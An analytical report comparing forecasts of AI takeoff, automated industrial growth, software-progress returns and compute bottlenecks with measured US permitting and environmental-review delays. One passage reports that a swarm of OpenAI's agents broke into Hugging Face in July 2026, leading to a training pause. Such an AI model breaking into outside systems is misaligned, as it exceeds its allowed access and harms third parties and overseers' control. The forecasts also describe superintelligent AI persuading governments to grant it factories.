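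They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate from past data that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, with both tripling each year. They also estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

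The observed gain per point is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity gain, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

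Construction delays don't affect the 15 per cent threshold, because the calculation holds computing power fixed. If AI crossed the threshold, progress could accelerate on existing chips in a software intelligence explosion, unless other bottlenecks stopped it.

Computing power can grow in a larger version of the model. More capable AI raises output or an AI company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data, making AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 per cent more output leads to 1 per cent more construction of computing power, an elasticity of 1. This elasticity is the closest thing in the model to a parameter for political delay.

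If, as the estimate of 9 per cent implies, the core loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, the loops that run through the economy would have to supply the other 40 per cent. If opposition halved the elasticity, so that 1 per cent more output led to only half a per cent more construction, those loops would need to be twice as strong to compensate.

Many political delays wouldn't change the elasticity, though. If a new rule makes every data centre cost 50 per cent more, 1 per cent more output still buys 1 per cent more computing power. If a rule adds two years to every project, it still buys the same increase, but the computing power arrives later. Either rule could slow the acceleration a lot without changing whether it can sustain itself in the model. But under a throughput limit, the elasticity falls to zero once the authorities are approving as much as they can, because extra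 output then leads to no extra construction.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss politics outside the model, more forcefully than Epoch AI does. They write that political and social barriers "could stop it in its tracks", and cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. They also expect even minor obstacles to deploying AI to slow companies' revenue, which would slow the growth of computing power. They include neither effect in their calculation of the threshold.

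### The parameters side by side

The table lists the setting in each model that comes closest to a political delay.

| Model | Loop simulated | Nearest parameter | Default value | Treatment of approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Computing power, automation, output and research | Investment in computing power | Varies between runs | Absorbed in data, if counted at all |
| GATE, AI hardware | Computing power, automation and output | Adjustment timescale | 2 years (range 1 to 4) | Verbal caveat; the data start at construction |
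| GATE, other capital | The same | Adjustment timescale | 1 year (range 0.5 to 2) | Absorbed in measured data |
| AI Futures Model | AI ability and AI research | Research speed-up before coding is fully automated | Lower than in the previous model | Absorbed in data, if counted at all |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms and AI ability, with an optional loop through the economy | Response of computing power to output | Elasticity of 1 | Verbal caveat |

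GATE's adjustment timescales are explicit parameters for delay in general, so a user who has measured how long permits take could raise them. The model would still represent the wait as a cost rather than as time that must pass. None of the models obviously assumes that regulatory requirements are waived, although GATE comes close because its planner never needs permission.

### What slower construction would do to takeoff

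GATE's default values imply that effective compute must grow about 900,000-fold between AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks and AI that can do them all, the interval Davidson calls takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in large training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. By a rough calculation, takeoff would last a little over five years if both trends continued at a constant pace.

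| Growth in training computation | Growth in effective compute | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5-fold a year | 13.5-fold a year | 5.3 years |
| 2.1-fold a year (half the pace) | 6.4-fold a year | 7.4 years |
| None | 3-fold a year | 12.5 years |

Halving the growth rate of training computation lengthens takeoff by about 40 per cent rather than doubling it, because algorithms keep improving. The calculation leaves out the feedback loops, which would speed up all three cases, and it treats progress in algorithms as independent of chips.

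The assumption that algorithms improve independently of the chip supply is the most doubtful part. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly in very large training runs, and researchers also need chips for their experiments. If better algorithms depend on more chips, a halt to construction would stretch takeoff well beyond 12.5 years or prevent it from finishing. But if AI could improve algorithms much faster than people do, takeoff could finish before the first delayed data centre was due to open.

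## Estimates of how fast robots and factories could multiply

The simulations of AI takeoff mostly treat factories and machines as one quantity that investment can increase. Two other analyses cover physical production in more detail and estimate how quickly machines could make more machines once they no longer need people to run them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses a few lines of arithmetic. Damon Binder's 2026 online series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses government data on 398 industries. Both estimate a doubling time of roughly a year. Both include the time needed to build a factory, but not the time needed to get permission.

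### Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with people still doing the physical work while AI directs them, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each worker advice. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, firms would become about three times as productive by being run as well as the best ones, and people who had lost office jobs would double the number of manual workers. (A commenter doubted the last part, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide.)

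Robots would then take over physical work, including making robots. Eventually the machines would shrink, since smaller machines can copy themselves faster, and nanotechnology would build almost anything from very small parts.

Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate is for robot factories, and it assumes today's physical technology plus plenty of cheap AI to control the machines. They reach it in two ways.

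Davidson and Hadshar put more trust in an estimate that compares what factories produce with what factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note gives these figures in billions, apparently by mistake.) If all that value were new factories and machines, manufacturers could replace their whole stock in about two years. Automated factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think would outweigh the cost of labour, and better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four. They settle on an estimate of a year or less.

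The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and twice as productively as the average person, does the work of six workers, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory, which is spread over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the makers have to recover that cost about ten times as fast. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years, at great expense. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about one year.

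Forethought's estimates aren't entirely consistent. In the main text, the first doublings take on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Forethought also notes in the appendix that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

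Both routes therefore include factory construction time, one as a minor correction and the other as a reason for higher costs. Davidson and Hadshar consider it minor because companies have built very ambitious factories in under a year "when people are really trying". Companies can speed up construction by adding crews, but they can't speed up planning approval by adding members to the planning board.

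The note mentions regulation only in its passage on AI-directed workers, the part of the explosion that needs the least construction. It says that how quickly companies adopt that arrangement will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". For the robot factories, it says only that people might choose not to automate everything and that "human bottlenecks" could slow things down. The note doesn't adjust any of its numbers for these factors, so it treats approvals only as a verbal caveat.

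The omission would matter more as the explosion went on. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. At that speed, a permit issued in a month could take longer than a doubling.

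### What an input-output table records

The comparison of $2.6 trillion with $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers need to copy themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. In its example, the column for aluminium smelting shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium. Companion tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns.

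The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The American government now collects the data for it every five years, and the latest tables cover 2017.

An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such a table. Suppose making $1 of machines a year takes 50 cents of steel and $1 worth of installed machines, and making $1 of steel a year takes $2 worth of installed machines. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $50 of steel. It therefore needs $100 of machines in its machine factories and another $100 in its steelworks, or $200 in all. If a tenth of these machines wear out each year, $20 of the new machines replace old ones and $80 are left for expansion. The economy can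 grow by 80/200, or 40 per cent a year.

That is its maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician. The economy reaches it only if the dollar value of the machines it makes is twice that of the steel. If it has too many steelworks, some of its machines stand idle or make steel that nobody can use.

With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes a matrix equation:

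(I − A − D) x = g K x

Here x lists the output of every industry. I is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. A gives the materials and services each industry uses up, D the capital it must replace, and K the capital it needs, all per dollar of output. The left side is what remains of each product after current use and replacement, and the right side is what is needed to expand every industry at the rate g. A computer finds the highest g that works, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix is heavy on machinery, metals and construction, and light on shops and hospitals.

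### Binder's growth rates

Binder adds two industries that hardly exist in the 2017 data, one that makes robot bodies and one that rents out computing power. He assumes a robot costs $30,000, so one that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. He keeps all other production methods as they were in 2017, including how much advertising data centres buy.

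The result depends more on how many hours the machines run than on what robots cost. Binder's middle case assumes emergency utilisation, the output that factory managers say they could sustain in a national emergency. His growth rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate. A rate of 0.59 a year makes the economy 80 per cent larger after one year.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
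| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour, today's operating hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing paid for, today's hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, emergency utilisation | 0.788 | 0.9 years |
| Emergency utilisation, with construction lags and costlier mining | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Machines running every hour of the week, with lags and costlier mining | 0.95 | 0.7 years |

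Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would double in just over two years at today's operating hours.

Mining gets more expensive because growth uses up the best deposits first. Metals are a small problem, partly because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a bigger problem because there isn't enough to build much more than one further copy of today's capital stock. Coal and gas would last longer, but if countries decided not to burn them, the economy would have to run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that this would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. Growth would also depend on solar farms and power lines, and Dourado finds that these face years of delay and many lawsuits.

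Binder allows for a legal obstacle in one case. The deep Pacific seabed holds more nickel and cobalt than all reserves on land, but he leaves those metals out of his estimates. He writes that the barrier to mining them is regulatory rather than technical, because the International Seabed Authority hasn't finished its rules. He doesn't apply the same caution to factories and power stations on land.

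### How construction time enters the model

A half-built factory produces nothing, but it has already used up steel and concrete that could have gone into something productive. Binder represents this with a lag τ, the time between making a capital good and putting it to use. If every kind of capital had the same lag, the growth rate g would follow from the rate without any lag, g₀:

g × e^(gτ) = g₀

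With a lag of one year, for example, Binder's rate of 0.788 would fall to 0.485 and the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. The doubling time rises by less than a year because plants already open keep producing.

Binder uses a lag of six months for buildings and other structures and one month for equipment. He reports that most factories take one to two years to build and that the best practice for large ones is about six months, citing Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days. Because builders use materials gradually, materials sit in an unfinished factory for only about half the construction time on average, so a six-month lag corresponds to a factory built in a year. He thinks robots working day and night could cut construction to between three and six months, so his six-month lag is fairly cautious as a forecast of how fast robots could build.

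Binder's estimate is much less conservative about the steps before construction, because it counts only the time from groundbreaking to operation. The 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai factory therefore exclude any time Tesla spent getting land and permission. Adding two years of permitting to every American factory would not change his construction figure. The Shanghai factory is also a best case for a car plant. The slowest industry in his model is electricity, and a power station needs a grid connection as well as a building.

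Binder's capital figures do include some of the cost of waiting. Tying up investors' money for two years at 5 per cent interest adds about 10 per cent to a project's cost, which shows up in the data. But he points out that ordinary interest rates greatly understate the value of time in a fast-growing economy. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 per year, an economy grows almost fivefold in two years. He corrects for this during construction but not during the wait for approval.

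Whether Binder should include approval time in the lag τ depends on what the wait delays. Before groundbreaking, a company has usually paid for little more than an option on the land, some engineering and its application fees, so if it can apply before its previous plants open, the wait ties up little physical capital. If it can't apply until they open, the whole approval time belongs in τ, and a wait of several years would cut growth far more than any lag Binder tries.

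### Why the first doubling takes longest

An economy can only grow at its maximum rate once it has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and houses for that and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of his series, Binder calculates how long changing the mix would take.

He begins with a simplified version in which investors build a separate, fully automated economy alongside the existing one. If they put 13 per cent of national output into it each year, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated economy can grow 130-fold in about seven doublings of its own.

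This result suggests that limiting investment might not slow the explosion much, since even a small automated economy would soon become a large one. But the calculation is based on the small economy expanding freely wherever it starts, and a local government that allowed one robot factory might not allow a hundred more.

The fuller version models 71 industries. A planner decides what to build at each moment while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth needs. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. Binder uses utilities to measure the growth of the whole economy, since everything else needs energy.

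| Energy output | Today's operating hours | Emergency utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At emergency utilisation, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4, and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the mix that grows fastest. Tearing down houses and shops for parts would speed up the shift to that mix by a few months at most, since most of them are in use and houses contain little that is useful for building factories.

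These figures assume that new capital works immediately. With a delay of half a year for construction and about five weeks for equipment, the first doubling of energy takes about 4 years instead of 2.4.

Lags slow growth more during this change than later. If the country invests half its output, energy doubles in 2.6 years without a lag, 4.3 years with a six-month lag, and 5.8 years with a one-year lag. Each year of lag therefore adds about three years to the first doubling, probably because the waits come one after another. The country has to build machine-tool factories before it can make enough machines for turbine factories, and it needs turbines before it can open power stations. Once all these industries are large, they can expand at the same time.

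Binder says the first doubling is unlikely to take much more than seven years unless construction lags are very long or people save very little. He considers very long lags implausible for robot builders. Such lags would be much more plausible if τ, the construction lag, also included the time needed for permits and grid connections.

He adds that early robot builders may be slower than experienced ones and that investors may take a while to move their money, both of which would delay the first doubling. But the economy may already have shifted towards robots and data centres by the time full automation is possible, which would give it a head start.

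### What "heavy regulation" could mean

Forethought's summary of its interview with Binder says output would double roughly every year even under "heavy regulation". The summary doesn't define the phrase, and the calculations in the first two parts of the series have no setting for regulation.

Binder's one-year doubling time probably already includes many of the costs of complying with American rules as they stood in 2017, because the data come from an economy that already had a lot of rules. The filters a power station has to fit to its chimneys count as part of its capital, and the fees a steel company pays to environmental lawyers count as an input. Binder's automated economy goes on paying for both.

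The phrase could also mean much stricter rules than today's. Binder's calculation with tenfold costs helps here, although he made it to allow for uncertainty about technology. A tax or safety standard that made robots and computing ten times as expensive would still leave a doubling time of just over two years. This is reasonable evidence that growth could continue under expensive rules.

He has no comparable evidence about slow ones. The tables list what a power station contains, but not how long its owner waited to build it. Because they cover only finished projects, they also leave out vetoed plants and can't show how an agency would cope if applications doubled every year. Binder finds similar growth rates in 18 rich countries with different planning systems, which suggests that the method mostly measures how people make things. The claim about heavy regulation is therefore fair for the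 cost of current rules but unsupported for long waits or bans.

In the third part of the series, *Going faster*, Binder finds higher growth rates when he uses older American tables. He expects China to grow faster than the United States because its economy relies more on labour, which robots can replace cheaply. Greater reliance on labour, rather than the lighter regulation of earlier decades, may also explain the higher rates from the older tables.

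Binder began the series by arguing that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. This leaves out the possibility that machines could do all the work while governments allow few new sites where they can work. He discusses that possibility later, in his August article, where he writes that regulations "will undoubtedly slow deployment" but thinks competition between states and countries makes deployment very hard to stop. He doesn't estimate how much regulations would slow it.

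### Robot supply, chips and other objections

Binder checks his model against Epoch AI's study of robot production, which starts from the supply of components such as motors and sensors. Epoch AI finds it plausible that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Production of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after full automation and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

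Epoch AI's and Binder's estimates are broadly compatible, though Epoch AI's is for robots made in a year and Binder's is for all robots in use. Neither estimate treats permits separately. Epoch AI's doubling times come from real companies, so they include any delays from the approvals those companies needed at a much smaller scale.

The comparison also tests only robot production, which is the easiest part of the model to scale up. Binder says that robots are a minor constraint compared with energy and raw materials. A company can make many robots in a few large buildings, perhaps converted car plants, whereas doubling the electricity supply requires building power stations and transmission lines in thousands of places. Even if robot production grew as fast as Epoch AI thinks possible, we would learn little about how long it would take to get permission to build a power line.

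Commenters on Binder's first post were more worried about chips. One thought doubling advanced chip production every year could be hard, because chipmaking is extremely complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. The shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by expanding production. He acknowledged that he hadn't looked into this in detail and that the tables might hide the problem within a larger industry.

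That seems to be a real weakness of the method. A table in dollars treats a scarce lithography machine like any other equipment of the same price, even though a factory can't replace it with more forklifts. Lack of an input can stop production even if very little is spent on it. But this weakness may be less serious than it looks. In GATE, doubling the world's AI hardware in a year costs ten times the normal price, and the economy in Binder's model still grows quickly when robots and computing cost ten times as much. If more chips can be bought, even at a very high price, a chip shortage alone probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Another commenter suggested that factories could rapidly expand production of less advanced chips, which don't need the most specialised machines.

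Several commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's note thought the estimates were too low, arguing that a superintelligent AI would skip humanoid robots and go straight to nanotechnology or engineered organisms. One asked why the doubling times of animals should limit what such an AI could design. But another argued that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make new ones, which takes about a year with current technology. Someone replied that duckweed runs on sunlight and doubles in days. If tiny machines could do the work of today's steelworks and car plants, explosive growth might need far fewer large building sites, though governments would almost certainly regulate self-copying machines.

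One commenter asked who would want so much output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others answered that countries could use any amount of production for an arms race or a grand project. Binder adds that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, so at his estimated speeds the world could produce that much within about a decade of full automation. His model assumes demand for each new factory and leaves out possible opposition from people who live near the site.

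## Why software progress can outrun physical construction

On Binder's estimates, an automated economy would take about a year to copy itself. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its chips almost at once. This is the basis of an argument that software could get far ahead of the physical economy:

1. Researchers can improve algorithms on chips they already have, so they need no new site.
2. A company needs no planning consent for work on its own computers.
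3. Factories and power plants need both a site and consent.
4. So software can make years' worth of progress while physical projects wait for approval.

The argument also assumes that progress on a fixed stock of chips won't soon fade, and that governments won't restrict the research itself.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if smarter AI makes better use of existing chips, it doesn't have to wait for new ones to keep improving. He describes a takeoff of about a year that ends with "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Sceptics expect scarce computing power to slow AI progress, and slow factory construction and regulation to keep AI from changing the economy quickly. If both bottlenecks hold, AI has to automate some of the economy, wait for more chips, improve a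 little and start again, which takes decades.

He attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. So if algorithms improved ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, AI would improve five times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes the same split, and its simulation also holds computing power constant.

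### When software progress sustains itself

The returns to software research are the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. If the returns are 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. Above 1, progress accelerates without new chips, and below 1 it slows down.

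If the returns are r, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort available per year, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

Estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several, including 1.2 from computer vision and 0.83 from computer chess. The table applies these two estimates to a hypothetical case in which the first doubling takes six months.

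| | Returns of 1.2 | Returns of 0.83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 10.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 21.5 months |
| Time to complete ten doublings | 3.1 years | 10.3 years |
| Efficiency after three years | 590 times the start | 24 times the start |

With returns of 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process first. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits.

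Software progress can outrun physical construction for at least a few years, even below the threshold for an intelligence explosion. If a power station waited three years for a permit, software would become 24 times as efficient in that time, although its progress would keep slowing.

The table assumes that AI can do every research task. Tadepalli instead models AI taking over a growing share of tasks while people do the rest. Progress then sustains itself only if two kinds of returns exceed 1. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to supply more AI labour, and the share of tasks left to people has to shrink fast enough that they don't slow overall progress.

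He estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks, based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In 49 per cent of his simulations, both exceed 1, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving now, since published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious constraint.

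### Do experiments need more chips?

An AI researcher usually has to train a model to test a promising idea. A million AI researchers could have far more ideas than they could test on a fixed stock of chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In a standard production function with that share, doubling the number of researchers while the chips stay the same raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This adjustment cuts the returns to a third, so returns of 1.2 would become 0.4. In the invented case, software would then be 12 times as efficient after three years instead of 590 times. Ho and Whitfill find that the adjustment brings all their central estimates of returns below 1.

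That production function assumes that labour can replace computing power moderately well. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how well it can. They use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds to that change by using much more computing per employee, that suggests each can replace the other.

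The elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers can keep raising research effort on a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, effort hits a ceiling however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu consider a software explosion implausible when it is below 1, because new ideas would have to get easier to find as research went on.

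Their two ways of measuring computing power give opposite answers. If they count raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour can easily replace it. If they count the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

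The answers differ because the leading models kept growing. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the leading model takes 100 times as much of it to train. A company that responds to the lower price by buying a lot more computing seems to be using it in place of people. But an experiment at the scale of the leading model now costs ten times as much as before. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on such experiments despite their rising cost seems unable to do without them.

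It's hard to say which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version based on raw computing power, but they point out that if it were correct, adding the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer. Calculating computing prices differently also lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. The version with large experiments depends on a guess that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third.

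How far software progress can outrun physical construction depends a lot on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same hardware. Researchers already rely on small experiments, so they would remove the computing bottleneck only if AI became better than people at learning from them and kept improving.

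Software progress could also speed up greatly despite a bottleneck. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83 and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, which would at first fit ten years of progress into four months. But this limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weight on labour and computing, an elasticity of 0.5 would allow only a twofold speed-up.

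Alexander accepts that limited computing power would slow research but thinks smarter AI could still make progress, for example by thinking faster than people. The AI 2027 team asked human researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander expects these small gains to compound. They might, but if the elasticity is well below 1, each gain would bring the research closer to its ceiling.

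If experiments do need more chips, a delay in building a data centre also slows software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a company's capacity would have grown at that rate, but a lack of permits keeps its stock of chips flat for a year. If computing power has the two-thirds share in research that Ho and Whitfill use, the company's research effort would end the year at 45 per cent of its level without the delay.

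The company could partly compensate by moving chips from serving customers to research. It could also run more AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But a chip can't run an AI researcher and test that researcher's ideas at the same time.

### Rules that reach the software directly

Improving an algorithm does not require planning permission, but a legislature could require a licence for each large training run or ban runs above a certain size. Either rule would restrict how a company could use chips it already owned.

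Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI could target efficiency, because his estimate of efficiency returns, 1.07, is only just above the threshold for a software explosion. In his model, a cap that lowered those returns by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion, however fast AI took over new tasks. If the true figure were at the top of his range, the cut would have to be 60 per cent. Enforcement also looks harder than it is for physical construction, because a regulator would need to know how efficient a company's unpublished algorithms were, whereas an unlicensed power plant is easy to see.

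Companies can also pause training on their own. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, when it was intended to prepare models for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

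Unlike an approval lag, a pause like this begins when something goes wrong, so a company can't plan around it by applying early. The company also decides when to resume, while rivals may carry on. OpenAI's pause covered only some training, so it may not have stopped researchers from looking for better algorithms.

A licence for each training run would be much closer to an approval lag, and it could slow software more than the same wait slows factories. A company can apply for several similar factories at once, but it can't easily apply early for a model whose design depends on the results of the previous one. If every three-month training run also needed a three-month review, and the company couldn't prepare the next model in the meantime, each generation would take twice as long. The same review would add only an eighth to the time it takes to build a two-year factory project.

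Software's main advantage may be that it moves faster than legislatures. Alexander thinks a one-year takeoff would leave no time to pass safety legislation, so a few people inside the companies would make the decisions. A law already in force would not have this problem. Alexander also expects AI to become good at hacking early on, which would put governments under intense pressure to step in. Cunningham and colleagues see signs of this in how the Trump administration, which had been more hands-off, reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model.

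### How much of the gap is political?

Physical growth would be slower than software progress even if nobody needed a permit. Copying an algorithm to a million chips takes no steel, but a second power station takes as much steel as the first. A chip factory takes about two years to build, while training a model takes about three months.

As construction gets faster, approvals account for a larger share of the gap between software and physical construction. If a chip factory needs two years of approval before construction can start, approval accounts for about half of the difference between the time needed to train a model and the time needed to open the factory. If robots could build the factory in six months, that share would rise to almost nine-tenths. Both shares are upper limits, because a company that applies early can build something else during part of the wait.

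Progress over several years gives a similar picture. In the invented case, software efficiency doubles between 4.6 and 9.2 times in the first three years, if computing power doesn't hold it back. In Binder's model, the first doubling of energy output takes about four years even without any wait for permits. Even a complete ban on building would therefore cost the economy less than one doubling in those three years. Almost all of the early gap would be technical. (A doubling of efficiency and a doubling of electricity are different things, so this is only a rough comparison.)

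Politics could matter much more later. With returns of 0.83, software would double fewer than three times in the following three years. An economy that by then was doubling every year would keep up, so if permit requirements prevented the economy from growing that fast, they could account for all further widening of the gap. With returns of 1.2, software would stay ahead whether or not permit requirements slowed the economy, until it reached some other limit.

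In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows. Progress can become rapid again only with better chips and new factories, and it picks up slowly at first. Waiting for approvals would then delay AI progress itself. Forethought says people have given relatively little strategic thought to scenarios like this.

### When superintelligence needs factories

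A software-first takeoff postpones the need for building permits but doesn't remove it. In Alexander's account, superintelligent AI in data centres plans which machines to build first, probably starting with humanoid robots, automated biology labs and 3D printers. It then asks for money, factories and government support.

He expects it to get all three. Investors would be eager, and AI companies are already worth enough to buy carmakers and their plants. Governments would help because they feared falling behind a rival, and because AI better than people at every trainable skill would also be better at persuasion. Once the AI outgrew existing factories, governments could give it a special zone with few rules, perhaps in a desert.

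Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber every hour. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could similarly convert industry in one year, though Alexander himself doubts this.

Willow Run shows how fast a country can build when its government wants the product and will pay almost anything for it. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a government would agree to such a project in peacetime. Alexander gives reasons to expect governments to waive the usual rules, but his forecast still depends on their doing so. The existing car plants he has in mind for the first robots would avoid some of the wait because they already have sites and buildings, but a plant that needed much more electricity might still have to join the interconnection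 queue.

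## Measured times for permits, grid connections and lawsuits

The forecasts of fast physical growth mostly leave out the time developers spend waiting for permission. In the United States, a full federal environmental review typically takes a little over two years. A new power plant typically starts operating about five years after its developer asks for a grid connection, and a lawsuit over an environmental review typically lasts 19 months. These figures can't be added together, because the stages overlap, part of the time is unrelated to approval, and most projects never need a full review or end up in court.

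### Full environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement for anything it builds, funds or approves that is likely to affect the environment significantly. The agency publishes a draft and responds to public comments before issuing the final version.

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, covers 1,903 statements that agencies finished in those years. It measures the time from an agency's announcement that it will write a statement to the publication of the final version.

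| Final statement published | Share finished within two years | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2016 | 21% | 3.5 years |
| 2017–2020 | 27% | 3.1 years |
| 2021–2024 | 39% | 2.4 years |
| 2024 alone | 41% | 2.2 years |

Some reviews take far longer than the median. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years. Slow reviews matter a lot for an industrial explosion because a factory is of little use without power. If a factory, a power plant and a transmission line each need a review, and the review times are independent, the chance that all three finish within the median time is one in eight.

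The council's figure leaves out the months an agency may spend on an application before it announces a review, and the time between the final statement and the formal decision, typically 2.8 months. But it includes time when nobody was working on the review, such as a year in which the developer stopped work on its application. The council couldn't subtract these pauses because agencies haven't consistently recorded them.

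An older figure of 4.5 years makes the improvement look bigger than it was. That figure is the mean time to the formal decision for 2010 to 2017 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2018). The median review time to that decision fell by about a year, from 3.6 years in the same period to 2.5 years in 2021 to 2024.

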